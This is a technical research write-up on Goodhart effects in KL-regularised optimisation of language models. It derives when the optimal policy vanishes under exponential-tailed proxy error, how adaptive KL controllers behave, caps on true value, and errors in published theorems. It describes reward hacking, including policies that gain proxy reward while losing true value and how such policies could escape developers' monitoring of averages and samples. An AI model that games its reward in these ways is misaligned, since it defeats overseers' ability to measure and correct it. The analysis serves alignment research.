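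A closer analogy comes from particle physics. In the 1960s Rolf Hagedorn, working at CERN, argued that the number of possible states of strongly interacting particles grows exponentially with energy. The probability weight of each state falls exponentially with energy, but more slowly at higher temperatures, so the partition function diverges at a finite temperature, about 1.7 × 10¹² kelvin. The penalised problem also combines a growing exponential with a falling one, except that the base probabilities fall and the weights grow. Hagedorn concluded that putting in more energy would create new particles while the temperature stayed at its limit. Similarly, the tilt in the penalised problem stays just below λ, however much divergence is allowed. Physicists later connected Hagedorn's limit with a change to another form of matter, in which the particles dissolve into quarks and heating can continue.

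## Can the optimum vanish while proxy reward is still modest?

For every gamma error, including the pure exponential, the optimal policy's expected proxy reward and KL divergence rise without limit as β falls to βc. A developer who lowers β gradually would see both climb before the optimum disappears. With other errors that have the same tail rate, the developer would get much less warning. In the main example below, there is no optimal policy for any β below βc, yet the optimal policy at βc has an expected proxy reward of 2, compared with 1.35 under the base policy, and a KL divergence of less than half a nat.

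The difference comes from the factor in front of exp(−λx). Keep true value constant, as before, and suppose that for large x the density of the error is proportional to

x^(−p)·exp(−λx).

The exponential has p = 0, and a gamma with shape k has p = 1 − k, so every gamma has p below 1. A power of x changes much more slowly than an exponential. It cannot make Z finite at a tilt above λ or infinite at a tilt below it, so the threshold stays at βc = 1/λ. At θ = λ, however, tilting cancels the exponential and leaves the power law x^(−p), so what happens there depends on p.

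### What is left at the threshold

At θ = λ, the partition function is finite if the area under x^(−p) is finite, which requires p > 1. The expected reward is finite if the area under x^(1−p) is finite, which requires p > 2.

When p is at most 1, Z(λ) is infinite, so at βc there is no tilted distribution and the objective has no upper bound, as with the pure exponential.

When 1 < p ≤ 2, the tilted distribution exists at βc, but its expected reward is infinite. Its KL divergence, which equals λ times the expected reward minus K(λ), is also infinite. Its score would be infinity minus infinity, so it cannot count as an optimum. Every policy with finite expected reward and divergence scores below βc·log Z(λ), but cutting off the tilted distribution at a high enough level gives a score arbitrarily close to that bound. If p = 2, λ = 1 and errors start at 1, the bound is 1.907. A cutoff at 1,000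 gives a policy that scores within about 0.001 of the bound, with an expected reward of 6.9. A cutoff at 1,000,000 gives a policy that scores within about a millionth of the bound, with an expected reward of 13.8.

When p is above 2, the expected reward and the divergence are both finite at βc, so the tilted distribution there is an optimal policy. At any smaller β, the objective is unbounded, so no optimal policy exists.

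The table gives the expected proxy reward of the optimal policy for λ = 1, again with errors from 1 upwards.

| β | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.68 | 1.48 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 1.71 | 1.47 |
| 1.1 | 5.26 | 2.58 | 1.75 |
| 1.01 | 24.7 | 4.26 | 1.94 |
| 1.001 | 158 | 6.38 | 1.99 |
| 1 | no optimal policy | no optimal policy | 2 |

With p = 2, the reward still diverges as β approaches βc, but only logarithmically, rising by about 2 each time the gap between them shrinks tenfold. With p = 3, it approaches a finite limit.

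A factor like this can arise naturally. Suppose outputs fall into many kinds, each with exponentially distributed error at its own rate, and the rates extend down to λ. If the share of outputs with a rate within u of λ shrinks like u^p, the combined error has a tail proportional to x^(−p)·exp(−λx). With p = 3, halving the distance to λ leaves an eighth as many outputs. The outputs with the lowest rates set the threshold, but they are too rare to raise the average much before β reaches it.

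Physicists classify the Hagedorn temperature, T_H, by the same exponent. The number of states at energy E typically grows like E^(−a)·exp(E/T_H). *The Hagedorn Temperature and Partition Thermodynamics* recounts that Cabibbo and Parisi found that the partition function in Hagedorn's model is finite at T_H but its higher derivatives diverge. Damian and Loaiza-Brito (2026), in *The Hagedorn Temperature as a Nonequilibrium Dynamical Bottleneck in String Thermodynamics*, show that the mean energy at T_H is infinite only if a is at most 2. *Hagedorn inflation of D-branes* has the same cutoff for a "limiting" temperature, which would take infinite energy to reach.

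Worked models fall on both sides of the cutoff. *Statistical Physics of Coding for the Integers* (Merhav, 2026) analyses a system with a = 0, which cannot reach the limiting temperature at any finite energy. Damian and Loaiza-Brito give a = 5/2 for a single long string in three extended dimensions, so a finite energy is enough to reach it.

### The case p = 3 in numbers

Under the base policy, the error has density x^(−3)·exp(−x)/0.1097 for x ≥ 1, where 0.1097 is the area that makes the total probability 1. At θ = 1 the exponential cancels and the density becomes 2x^(−3), whose mean is exactly 2. The partition function there is 0.5/0.1097 ≈ 4.56, so K(1) ≈ 1.517 and the divergence is

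KL = 1 × 2 − 1.517 ≈ 0.48 nats.

The KL divergence is 0.24 nats at β = 1.1 and 0.42 nats at β = 1.01. Someone tracking it and the average reward would have no reason to expect a problem at β = 1.

The frequency of large errors changes much more than the average does. Under the base policy, about 0.00003% of outputs have an error above 10. The share is 0.004% at β = 2, 0.3% at β = 1.1 and 1% at β = 1. The variance of the reward also grows, from 0.17 under the base policy to 1.5 at β = 1.1 and 4.5 at β = 1.01, and it is infinite at the threshold. A developer who monitors the variance would therefore get some warning when p = 3, but not when p is larger. With p = 4, the optimal policy at βc has a mean reward of 1.5 and a variance of only 0.75.

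### Does a fixed KL budget help?

Instead of charging for each nat, a developer can set a budget k and look for the highest expected proxy reward among policies whose divergence from the base is at most k. Such a budget always keeps expected reward finite. The identity used earlier to find the optimal policy can be written, for any tilt θ below λ, as

KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π‖π_θ) + θ·E[U] − K(θ).

As before, this bounds the expected reward:

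E[U] ≤ (k + K(θ))/θ,

which is finite whatever p is.

This proves the upper half of Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues. The theorem states that if a distribution is light-tailed, then bounding the divergence from it also bounds the mean, and the mean returns to its original value as the divergence goes to zero. Setting θ = √k gives the upper side of the second claim, because the bound becomes √k + K(√k)/√k, which approaches the base policy's mean as k goes to zero. Their proof uses Lagrange multipliers and assumes the extreme policy is a tilted distribution. That assumption fails for large budgets when p is above 2, but the argument above does not need an extreme policy to exist.

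The bound is also as tight as possible. *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* (Csiszár and Breuer, 2015) proves that its minimum over all θ equals the highest expected reward that policies within the budget can reach or approach. If p is at most 2, this minimum occurs at a tilt below λ, and the corresponding tilted distribution attains that reward. Every budget then has an optimal policy, even though the penalised problem has none at βc.

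If p is above 2, an optimal policy exists only for budgets up to the divergence of the tilted distribution at λ, which is 0.48 nats in the example. Csiszár and Breuer call this the critical value of the budget. Above it, the smallest bound is the one at θ = λ itself. Proposition 3 of Breuer and Csiszár states, in the notation used here, that the supremum of expected reward is then

(k + K(λ))/λ,

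and that no distribution attains it.

The identity above explains why. A policy could reach the bound at θ = λ only if its divergence from π_λ, the tilted distribution at λ, were zero. The policy would then have to be π_λ itself, whose expected reward is only 2. But policies can come arbitrarily close to the bound because π_λ has a power-law tail. Breuer and Csiszár apply their own heavy-tail theorem, Proposition 2, with π_λ as the base, then mix a little of the resulting distribution into π_λ.

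For example, when p = 3 and the budget is 2 nats, the supremum is 3.517. Starting from π_λ, we choose a high level t and raise the total probability of outputs with errors above t until the divergence from the base policy reaches 2 nats, keeping relative probabilities within each side of t unchanged.

| Level t | Share of outputs above t | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.7% | 3.40 |
| 100 | 0.76% | 3.491 |
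| 1,000 | 0.076% | 3.513 |
| 10,000 | 0.0076% | 3.516 |

Each step down the table puts less probability further out and earns slightly more. In the limit the extra probability vanishes, its contribution to the average stays at about 1.5, and no policy is left that has both. (The later rows are out of reach in practice. Under the base policy, an error above 100 has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹, so training that learns from sampled outputs would not find one.)

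Near-optimal policies also resemble one another. Csiszár and Breuer show that if a policy is within the budget and its expected reward is within ε of the supremum, it diverges from π_λ by at most λε. In the example, a policy within 0.01 of the supremum is within 0.01 nats of π_λ. The two policies' probabilities for any set of outputs therefore differ by at most about 7 percentage points, by a standard inequality. This holds whether the budget is 1 nat or 1,000. Nearly all of the additional budget goes into making rare outputs more extreme, and a small sample of outputs would look much the same at either budget.

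A KL budget limits the average reward but constrains the tail much less. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) shows that a distribution has finite KL divergence from an exponential essentially whenever its mean is finite, even if it has a power-law tail. The paper also shows that any heavier tail possible at some finite divergence is possible at arbitrarily small divergences. Lowering the budget therefore reduces how often extreme outputs can occur, but it does not rule out a power-law tail.

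### Budgets and penalties are not interchangeable

Work on language models often treats the KL-penalty and KL-budget forms of the problem as equivalent. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) writes the solution for a given budget as a tilted distribution whose multiplier, which plays the role of β, is chosen so that the divergence equals the budget. In the example with p = 3, however, no multiplier gives a divergence above 0.48 nats.

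The shape of the reward–KL frontier shows what goes wrong. For the pure exponential, the slope of the frontier falls towards 1/λ without reaching it. With p above 2, it reaches 1/λ at the critical budget, and from there on the frontier is a straight line. In the example, the highest reward at k nats is k + 1.517, so the penalised objective along the line is

1.517 + (1 − β)·k.

At β = 0.99 the objective has no maximum, but it rises by only 0.01 per nat, so a policy has to move about 100 nats to gain one unit. The optimum disappears abruptly, but the incentive to move away from where it was is very weak at first.

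Because of the same flatness, imperfect training slightly above the threshold can produce a high proxy reward even when the optimal policy's is modest. At β = 1.01, the optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.94 and scores 1.512, while some policies 10 nats from the base have expected rewards of almost 11.5 and score about 1.417. Training that ends 0.1 below the best score could therefore produce about six times the optimal policy's proxy reward. At βc itself, policies with arbitrarily high expected reward score arbitrarily close to the optimum.

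### What an adaptive controller does

Many training runs combine the two approaches by keeping the penalty and adjusting β until the divergence matches a target. The rule that Ziegler and colleagues used raises β when the divergence is above target and lowers β when it is below. Each update changes β by a tenth of the divergence's percentage deviation from the target. That deviation is capped at 20%, so β moves by at most 2% per update.

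Suppose training keeps the policy close to the optimum for the current β, and the controller targets a KL divergence of 8 nats. For the pure exponential with λ = 1, only β ≈ 1.096 gives this divergence, and the controller can settle there with a mean error of 11.4. One full downward step would then raise the optimal policy's divergence to 10.9 nats. Larger targets put β closer to the threshold. At 50 nats the required β is about 1.019, and a full downward step would take it below the threshold.

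With p = 2, a suitable β also exists, but for 8 nats it is about 1.00003. Most adjustments would overshoot such a narrow target, and β would keep moving back and forth across βc.

With p = 3, no β gives an optimal policy with a divergence of 8 nats. At every β from 1 upwards the optimal policy's divergence is at most 0.48 nats, so the controller keeps lowering β until it falls below βc. The objective then has no maximum, and continued training can push the divergence past 8 nats. The controller responds by raising β above βc again, where the optimum is within half a nat of the base. If the policy changes quickly compared with β, the divergence swings between these extremes. If it changes slowly, the controller may hold the divergence near 8 nats with β close to βc. But the penalised objective is almost flat there, so which policy emerges depends largely on the details of training.

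Other controllers differ in how far they can overshoot. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes a rule that halves β when the divergence is below two-thirds of its target and doubles it when the divergence is above one and a half times the target. A single halving takes any β between βc and 2βc below βc. But the rule measures the divergence between successive policies, so it limits how much each update changes the policy, not the total distance from the base policy.

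*Pixelis* (2026) uses a controller that also responds to accumulated past misses and to how quickly the miss is changing, which reduces overshoot. It keeps β between 0.001 and 100. A lower limit prevents a crossing only if it is above βc, or equal to βc when p is above 2. With p = 3, a limit that high would also keep the optimal policy's divergence at or below 0.48 nats, so the controller could never reach a target of 8.

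## How much true value is gained before the threshold?

When every output has the same true value, all of the gain in proxy reward is error. Now suppose that V varies and is independent of X under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues describe optimising a proxy as a mix of desirable optimisation for V and undesirable optimisation for X, and under independence these two parts separate exactly. If V has the lighter tail, then as β falls to βc, the mean error can grow without bound, but the expected true value approaches a finite limit.

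### The cap

The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each output by exp(θU), which is exp(θV) times exp(θX). Under independence the base probability of a pair (v, x) is also a product, so the policy tilts V and X separately, each by the same θ, and they remain independent. The log-partition function is then a sum, K = K_V + K_X, and the expected true value is

E[V] = K_V′(1/β).

This derivative increases with θ because its derivative is the tilted variance of V. So lowering β raises expected true value as long as an optimal policy exists. But θ cannot exceed λ. If V has a tail rate above λ, or a tail that falls faster than any exponential, K_V is smooth at λ, and E[V] approaches K_V′(λ) as θ approaches λ.

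For a Gaussian V with mean 0 and variance σ², K_V(θ) = σ²θ²/2. The expected true value is σ²/β, and its cap is λσ². The KL divergence also adds two terms, θ²σ²/2 for the value and the familiar expression for the error. The table uses λ = σ = 1 and purely exponential error.

| β | Mean true value | Mean error | KL from value (nats) | KL from error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
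| 1.1 | 0.91 | 11 | 0.41 | 7.6 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 101 | 0.49 | 95 |

True value accounts for a third of the proxy reward gained since the base policy at β = 2, but only 1% at β = 1.01. If a developer could optimise V directly, the same divergence would produce far more true value. Mean true value would reach 4.0 at 8.0 nats, the total divergence at β = 1.1, and 13.8 at 96 nats, the total at β = 1.01.

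The cap arises because the KL divergence needed per unit of gain grows without limit for true value but not for error. When the mean of V is v, raising it takes v/σ² nats per unit. When the mean error is m, raising it takes λ − 1/m nats per unit, which never exceeds λ. The optimal policy raises both means until these rates are equal, so the rate for V never exceeds λ either. That rate reaches λ at v = λσ², which is therefore the cap.

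The cap is higher when the errors are small relative to the spread in value. Measured in standard deviations of V, it is λσ, the ratio of V's standard deviation σ to the typical overshoot 1/λ. When λ = 1, the policy can gain up to two standard deviations if σ = 2, but at most half of one if σ = 0.5.

Suppose answers are either good, worth 1, or bad, worth 0, and the base policy gives a good answer 1% of the time. Tilting multiplies the odds of a good answer by exp(θ). With λ = 1, this factor stays below e, which caps the share of good answers at 2.7%. Raising the cap to 50% would require a 99-fold increase in the odds, and so λ = 4.6. The typical overshoot would then be less than a quarter of the difference in value between a good answer and a bad one.

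The error's distribution affects the cap only through its tail rate, but it also determines how much KL divergence is needed to reach the cap. With purely exponential error, the policy approaches the cap only as the divergence goes to infinity. With the p = 3 error from the previous section, an optimal policy exists at βc. If V is a standard Gaussian, that policy has a mean true value of exactly 1, a mean error of 2, and a total KL divergence of 0.98 nats.

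### When value has the heavier tail

In the next table, the error is still exponential with λ = 1, but V varies. An optimal policy exists for every β above the threshold, and the last two columns give the limits as β falls to the threshold.

| True value V | Mean V under base policy | Threshold for β | Limit of mean V | Limit of mean X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for 1% of outputs, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.027 | infinite |
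| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Exponential, rate 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Exponential, rate 1.1 | 0.91 | 1 | 10 | infinite |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| Exponential, rate 0.5 | 2 | 2 | infinite | 2 |

When V's rate is only slightly above the error's, the cap on mean true value is high and has little effect until β is close to the threshold. If V's rate is 1.1, the optimal policy at β = 1.1 has a mean true value of 5.2 and a mean error of 11. At β = 1.01, the means are 9.1 and 101.

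When V and X have equal rates, their means can both diverge. If both are exponential, each supplies half of the proxy reward at every β. If V is instead a gamma variable with shape 3 and the same rate, it supplies three quarters. But if V's density has an extra factor of x^(−3), as in the p = 3 example, the mean of V approaches 2 while the mean of a purely exponential error still diverges.

In the earlier example with rates of 0.5 for V and 1 for X, where V sets the threshold, the optimal policy at β = 2.02 has a mean true value of 202 and a mean error of 1.98. More than 99% of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true value. A developer who keeps β well above the threshold in this case gives up true value and reduces the error very little.

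Finding out which case applies requires some measurement of V itself, because the proxy reward U can have the same distribution in both. For example, if the two distributions are swapped, so that V has rate 1 and X has rate 0.5, the distribution of U doesn't change. The optimal policy then has the same expected proxy reward and the same KL divergence at every β, but at β = 2.02 it has gained less than 1 unit of true value instead of 200.

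### Selecting the highest-scoring outputs

Kwa and colleagues also use a second, simpler model of optimisation: sampling from the base policy and keeping only outputs with U above a threshold t. With exponential error, this leads to the same cap.

An output with value v passes if its error exceeds t − v. For v below t, the probability of this is

exp(−λ(t − v)) = exp(−λt)·exp(λv).

The first factor is the same for every output, so selection reweights values by exp(λv), a tilt of exactly λ at any threshold. Outputs with v above t are an exception because they pass regardless of their error, but if V has the lighter tail, their share of the selected outputs becomes negligible as t rises. The expected true value of the selected outputs therefore approaches K_V′(λ).

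For a standard Gaussian V and λ = 1, the averages have closed forms. Selecting a share P of the base policy's outputs gives a KL divergence of log(1/P) nats. The last column gives the mean true value of the tilted policy with the same divergence.

| Threshold t | Share selected | KL (nats) | Mean U | Mean V | Mean V, tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 0.77 | 2.2 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
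| 2 | 21% | 1.56 | 3.0 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 8.2% | 2.51 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 3.0% | 3.50 | 5.0 | 0.999 | 0.83 |

Selecting the top 8% of outputs gains nearly all the attainable value. Selection also gains more true value per nat than the tilted policy, although the tilted policy has the higher proxy reward (5.5 against 4.0 at 2.51 nats). This is because selection ignores how far an output exceeds the threshold, which carries almost no information about V when the error is exponential. The tilted policy gives more weight to outputs that exceed the threshold by more, so most of its additional divergence goes into larger errors.

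With purely exponential error, no other reweighting based on U can beat the cap either. Suppose a policy multiplies the probability of each output by w(U), for any non-negative function w. The average multiplier for outputs of value v is

∫₀^∞ w(v + x)·λ·exp(−λx) dx = exp(λv) · λ∫ᵥ^∞ w(u)·exp(−λu) du.

The factor exp(λv) is the full tilt by λ. The remaining factor never increases with v, because the range of integration shrinks as v rises, so it cannot raise the mean of V above K_V′(λ). This limit applies to the tilted policy, selection above a threshold, and best-of-N, which draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

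The argument fails if the error is exponential only in its far tail, because the mean true value can then rise above the cap and fall back. In the earlier example, 99% of outputs have no error, the other 1% have exponential errors with λ = 1, and V is a standard Gaussian. At a threshold of 3, which 0.2% of outputs pass, most of the selected outputs are free of error and the mean true value is 2.4. It falls to 1.3 at a threshold of 4 and to 1.01 at 5, because most of the selected outputs now have errors. This happens even though V and X are independent and X is light-tailed.

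Kwa and colleagues write that independence and light-tailed error together prevent this kind of decline, citing their Theorem 4. The theorem concerns the KL-penalised optimum, for which value does rise steadily until the threshold. The statement does not carry over to selection. Under independence there is at least a floor: *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical write-up of the proofs behind their results on selection, shows that selecting for high U never leaves expected true value below its average under the base policy. (Linking error to value removes this floor.)

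When V and X have equal tail rates, their average shares of a large total don't show how it is split in individual cases. If both are exponential with the same rate and their sum is t, V is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and t. With an extra power-law factor, the split can be much more lopsided. *Asymptotics of higher-order conditional tail moments for convolution-equivalently distributed losses* (Chen, Wang and Cheng, 2025) studies investment losses with tails of this kind, including the inverse Gaussian distribution, which has p = 3/2. Its Theorem 2.1 implies that when the total of n identically distributed losses exceeds a large x, each contributes x/n on average, as symmetry suggests. But if one loss is also known to exceed some fixed fraction of x, however small, its expected size is close to x. For V and X, this means that a selected output with a very high score is almost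 all value or almost all error, with even odds.

### The plateau of El-Mhamdi and Hoang

A published theorem already contains a special case of the cap. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a measure (U) that equals a goal (V) plus an independent discrepancy (X). They examine how the goal, and its correlation with the measure, behave among the outputs with the highest measured scores.

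In their Theorem 1, the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is exponential with rate λ. Once the threshold is at least 1, no output can pass on value alone, and the reweighting by exp(λv) is exact. The expected goal then stays at

(1/λ) · (λe^λ − e^λ + 1) / (e^λ − 1),

however far the threshold rises. This is K_V′(λ) for a uniform V, so the KL-penalised optimum approaches the same number. At λ = 1 it is 0.58, compared with 0.5 for the base policy, and selecting the top 63% of outputs is already enough to reach it. At λ = 10 the plateau is 0.90, and at λ = 0.1 it is only 0.51.

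On the plateau, the correlation between goal and measure is zero. Because the exponential error is memoryless, an output that passes the threshold exceeds it by 1/λ on average, whatever its true value, so a higher score no longer indicates a better output. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Further optimisation neither raises nor lowers the average true value.

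The paper states the theorem in terms of a noise-to-signal ratio ε, the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal, but its conversion from ε to λ appears to contain an error. It takes the variance of the goal to be 1 and sets λ = 1/(ε√12). But a variable that is uniform between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, which gives λ = √12/ε, and a variance of 1 would give λ = 1/ε. At ε = 1/256, the value used in the plots, the paper's conversion gives λ ≈ 74 and a plateau of 0.986, while the corrected conversion gives λ ≈ 887 and a plateau of 0.999. The error does not affect the theorem when it is stated in λ.

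Optimisation can keep raising true value even when the correlation between V and U is near zero, because correlation measures how well the score ranks the selected outputs, not how good they are on average. Suppose V and X are both exponential with rate 1, and only outputs with U above 100 are selected. The correlation among these outputs is only about 0.02, because V could be almost anything between 0 and the total. Yet their mean true value is about 50, and it keeps growing with the threshold. Gaussian value and error behave similarly. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 2, the correlation tends to zero very slowly, while the expected goal rises without limit.

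### Checking the general theorems

In Theorem 4, Kwa and colleagues make the most direct published claim about true value under a KL penalty. They state that the optimal policy's expected true value tends to infinity as β tends to 0 if X and V are both light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution. In the accompanying discussion, they add that X and V must be independent.

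A Gaussian V with an independent exponential X meets all these conditions. But no optimal policy exists for β at or below 1/λ, so the limit as β goes to 0 is undefined. Every optimal policy that does exist has an expected true value below λσ². The theorem therefore fails as stated, as the values 0.50, 0.91 and 0.99 in the first table suggest.

The gap is visible in the proof, which first takes the tilted distribution as the optimum at every β and so assumes that Z is always finite. It then splits the outputs at the median of U and bounds E[V] from below by an expression that contains half of E[V]. The last step sets the limit of that term to infinity, which assumes the result being proved.

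A slightly stronger condition repairs the result. Let V and X be independent, let their exponential averages be finite at every tilt, and let V have no upper limit. Then every positive β has an optimal policy, with E[V] = K_V′(1/β). Suppose this stayed below some number M for all β. Since K_V(0) = 0, K_V(θ) could never exceed Mθ. But V exceeds M + 1 with some positive probability q, so

K_V(θ) ≥ (M + 1)θ + log q,

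which is larger than Mθ once θ is large enough. So E[V] must tend to infinity. The repaired theorem covers Gaussian error, and continuity of U turns out to be unnecessary. It excludes exponential error, to which the paper's broader claim, that light-tailed error lets weaker penalties achieve arbitrarily high utility, does not extend.

Theorems 5 and 6 of the same paper concern selection, and neither covers exponential error. Under Theorem 5, the expected true value of selected outputs falls back to its base average as the threshold rises. The theorem requires V to have a sufficiently lighter tail than X, and X to be subexponential in the heavy-tailed sense. This means that the ratio of the probability that the sum of two independent errors exceeds x to the probability that one error does must approach 2 as x grows. For an exponential, that ratio is 1 + λx, which grows without limit.

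Under Theorem 6, expected true value tends to infinity if V has no upper limit and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero. An exponential X doesn't meet the second condition because it is memoryless, so the ratio is always exp(−λ). *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* notes that the proof also works with any other fixed step in place of 1, but an exponential X still fails the condition because a step of c gives a constant ratio of exp(−λc).

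A single formula connects the two theorems. Chen and colleagues use a standard class of exponential-like tails, for which P(X > t − y)/P(X > t) approaches exp(γy) as t grows. For such errors, selection at a high threshold tilts V by γ, so if V's tail is light enough, its mean approaches K_V′(γ). When γ = 0, this limit is the base average, as in Theorem 5. As γ goes to infinity, the limit tends to the upper limit of V, which is infinite in Theorem 6. An exponential tail has γ = λ, which gives the cap K_V′(λ). For a standard Gaussian V, the limit is γ.

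Asmussen, Hashorva and colleagues (2017), in *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums*, call exponential and near-exponential tails the borderline between light and heavy. A large sum of heavy-tailed variables usually has one large term and the rest ordinary, whereas the terms tend to be large together when the tails are lighter than exponential. For two variables with different tails, they suggest looking for the split of the total at which the two hazard rates (density divided by tail probability) are equal.

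This shows how sharp the borderline is. Suppose V's tail falls like exp(−v²), roughly a Gaussian with variance ½, and the error's tail falls like exp(−x^a). For a between 1 and 2, the rule puts the value in a large total t at about

(a/2)·t^(a−1).

At a = 1 this is ½ for every t, which equals the cap λσ². At a = 1.5 it is 0.75·√t, or 7.5 when t = 100. At a = 1.1 it is 0.87 when t = 100 and only 2.2 when t is a million. So an error with a slightly lighter tail than an exponential satisfies Theorem 6, and expected true value goes to infinity, but too slowly to be useful. In practice, the cap matters for a range of tails near the exponential.

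*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies rewards by the same exponent. Gaussian tails have exponent 2, exponential tails have exponent 1, and tails with an exponent below 1 count as heavy. The paper attributes the failure of KL regularisation to heavy tails. That is right for the most severe failure, in which proxy reward rises without limit at almost no divergence. But when true value is Gaussian, a KL penalty already fails to deliver unlimited true value if the error has exponent 1.

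Kwa and colleagues didn't test exponential error, the borderline case, though it would be easy to add to their experiments. They simulated best-of-N with N up to 65,536, drawing independent values and errors from several distributions. With normal error, true value kept rising with N. With lognormal or Student-t error it generally rose and then declined, and with the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution it never rose much above zero. In their setup, V has a standard deviation of 2 and most of the errors have a standard deviation of 1. An exponential error with a standard deviation of 1 has λ = 1, so for normal V the cap would be 4. True value should level off there well before N reaches 65,536, whereas with normal error it should be about 7.7 at that N.

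Some summaries of this literature claim more than the theorems prove. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) draws on El-Mhamdi and Hoang and on a follow-up by Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) to argue that the relative thickness of the two tails mainly determines the outcome, though it acknowledges that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions. Majka and El-Mhamdi tabulate outcomes by whether the goal and the discrepancy are light- or heavy-tailed. Their entry for two light tails is based on Gaussian variables, so it doesn't establish what happens when the discrepancy is exponential.

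*Take Goodhart Seriously* also states that the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation lowers the true goal, can be avoided only if the discrepancy has a thinner tail than the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 1 is a counterexample, because its exponential discrepancy has a much thicker tail than its goal, which is confined between 0 and 1, but the goal still rises to a plateau and stays there.

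## What happens to true value past the threshold, or when error and value are linked?

With independent error, the optimal policy's expected true value approaches a cap as β falls to βc. Below βc there is no optimal policy, so the objective no longer determines a single expected true value. Policies can reach arbitrarily high scores with almost any true value.

### Policies that score without limit

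Let the true value V be a standard Gaussian, the error be exponential with λ = 1, and β = 0.8, which is below βc = 1. One family of policies keeps the distribution of V unchanged and makes the error exponential with mean m. As m rises, the objective, 0.2m + 0.8·(1 + ln m), grows without limit, while expected true value stays at 0, its average under the base policy.

Another family stretches the error in the same way and also shifts V to a mean of v. V and X stay independent, so their KL divergences add. The shift contributes v²/2 nats and changes the objective by v − 0.4v² for every m.

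| Mean error m | Objective, v = 0 | Objective, v = −5 | Objective, v = +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | −10.4 | −0.4 |
| 100 | 24.5 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| 1,000 | 206 | 191 | 201 |

The base policy scores 1, so a policy that lowers mean true value to −5 scores well above it once the mean error is 100. Any other change to V that adds finite KL divergence and leaves V with a finite mean adds to the objective only a constant that 0.2m eventually outweighs. The shift in true value can also grow with the error. If v = −√m/2, true value goes to minus infinity as m grows while the objective goes to plus infinity, and if v = +√m/2, both go to plus infinity.

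For any given mean error m, the objective is still highest at v = 1/β = 1.25. But this effect is small compared with the gain available from more error. About 75 extra units of mean error make up for a shift to v = −5.

### What training reaches

Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about heavy-tailed error. They describe their low-KL, high-reward policies as one family among many and say that the outcome depends on training dynamics. They write that KL divergence might go to zero, but that more likely reward and divergence both go to infinity, which could let true value rise too. With exponential error, only the second outcome is possible, because a bound on the divergence also bounds the reward.

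Two simple optimisers show how much the dynamics matter. The first adjusts v and the mean error m by gradient ascent on the objective. The rate of change of v is 1 − 0.8v, so v settles at 1.25, above the cap of 1 for optimal policies. Meanwhile, m keeps growing, eventually by 0.2 per unit of training time.

The second optimiser works directly on output probabilities, changing each output's log-probability at a rate of U − β·log(π/π₀), plus a constant that keeps the total probability at 1. Starting from the base policy, it moves through the tilted distributions, with the tilt obeying dθ/dt = 1 − βθ. At β = 0.8, θ reaches λ = 1 after about 2.0 units of time. At that point the mean error becomes infinite, while the mean true value is exactly 1. The first optimiser has the same mean true value at that time, but its mean error is 2.4.

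The second optimiser's result also depends on the starting policy. If training begins from a policy whose V has mean v₀ and whose error is still that of the base policy, mean true value at the moment of divergence is 1 + 0.2v₀. This is 0 for v₀ = −5 and 2 for v₀ = +5.

Some methods move the reference policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) compares gradient ascent using a fixed reference with a method that resets the reference to the current policy every 100 steps. In its worked example, the method with resets keeps improving. With exponential error, resets would also use up the margin above the threshold. If each round ends at its optimum, it adds 1/β to the total tilt. At λ = 1 and β = 10, nine rounds bring the tilt to 0.9. The tenth would bring it to 1, so that round has no optimum, even though β is ten times βc.

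When no optimum exists, the result depends on when training stops. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of this kind of training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They set the penalty to zero in nearly all their reinforcement learning runs, and the KL divergence rose throughout training. Adding a penalty had the same effect on true score as stopping earlier. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N also gave different true scores at equal KL divergence.

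Below βc, the objective scores rare, enormous errors almost the same as frequent, moderate ones. At β = 0.8, a policy that matches the base policy 99% of the time and makes errors above 100,000 the other 1% of the time scores 201. A policy with the same mean reward and exponentially distributed errors throughout scores 206. Developers could miss the first policy's extreme rewards, because in a small sample it would look like the base policy.

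But sampling would never find an error that large, since its base probability is exp(−100,000), and if it did, the reward would stand out in the logs. A gradual rise in error is more plausible, and it would show up as a rising average rather than as obvious outliers. When errors are exponential, the largest of 1,000 errors is about 7.5 times the mean, whether the mean is 2 or 200. These checks become less reliable if people can inspect only a few outputs, or if a future system can work out which outputs score highest without first producing them in training.

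### When hacking costs value

So far, a larger error has not made an output any worse. In practice, the effort that goes into exploiting a flaw in the proxy often comes at the expense of quality. Suppose each output has a hacking intensity H, exponential with rate λ, which adds H to the error and subtracts aH from true value. Let W, an independent standard Gaussian, be the part of true value that hacking does not affect. Then

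V = W − aH and U = W + (1 − a)H.

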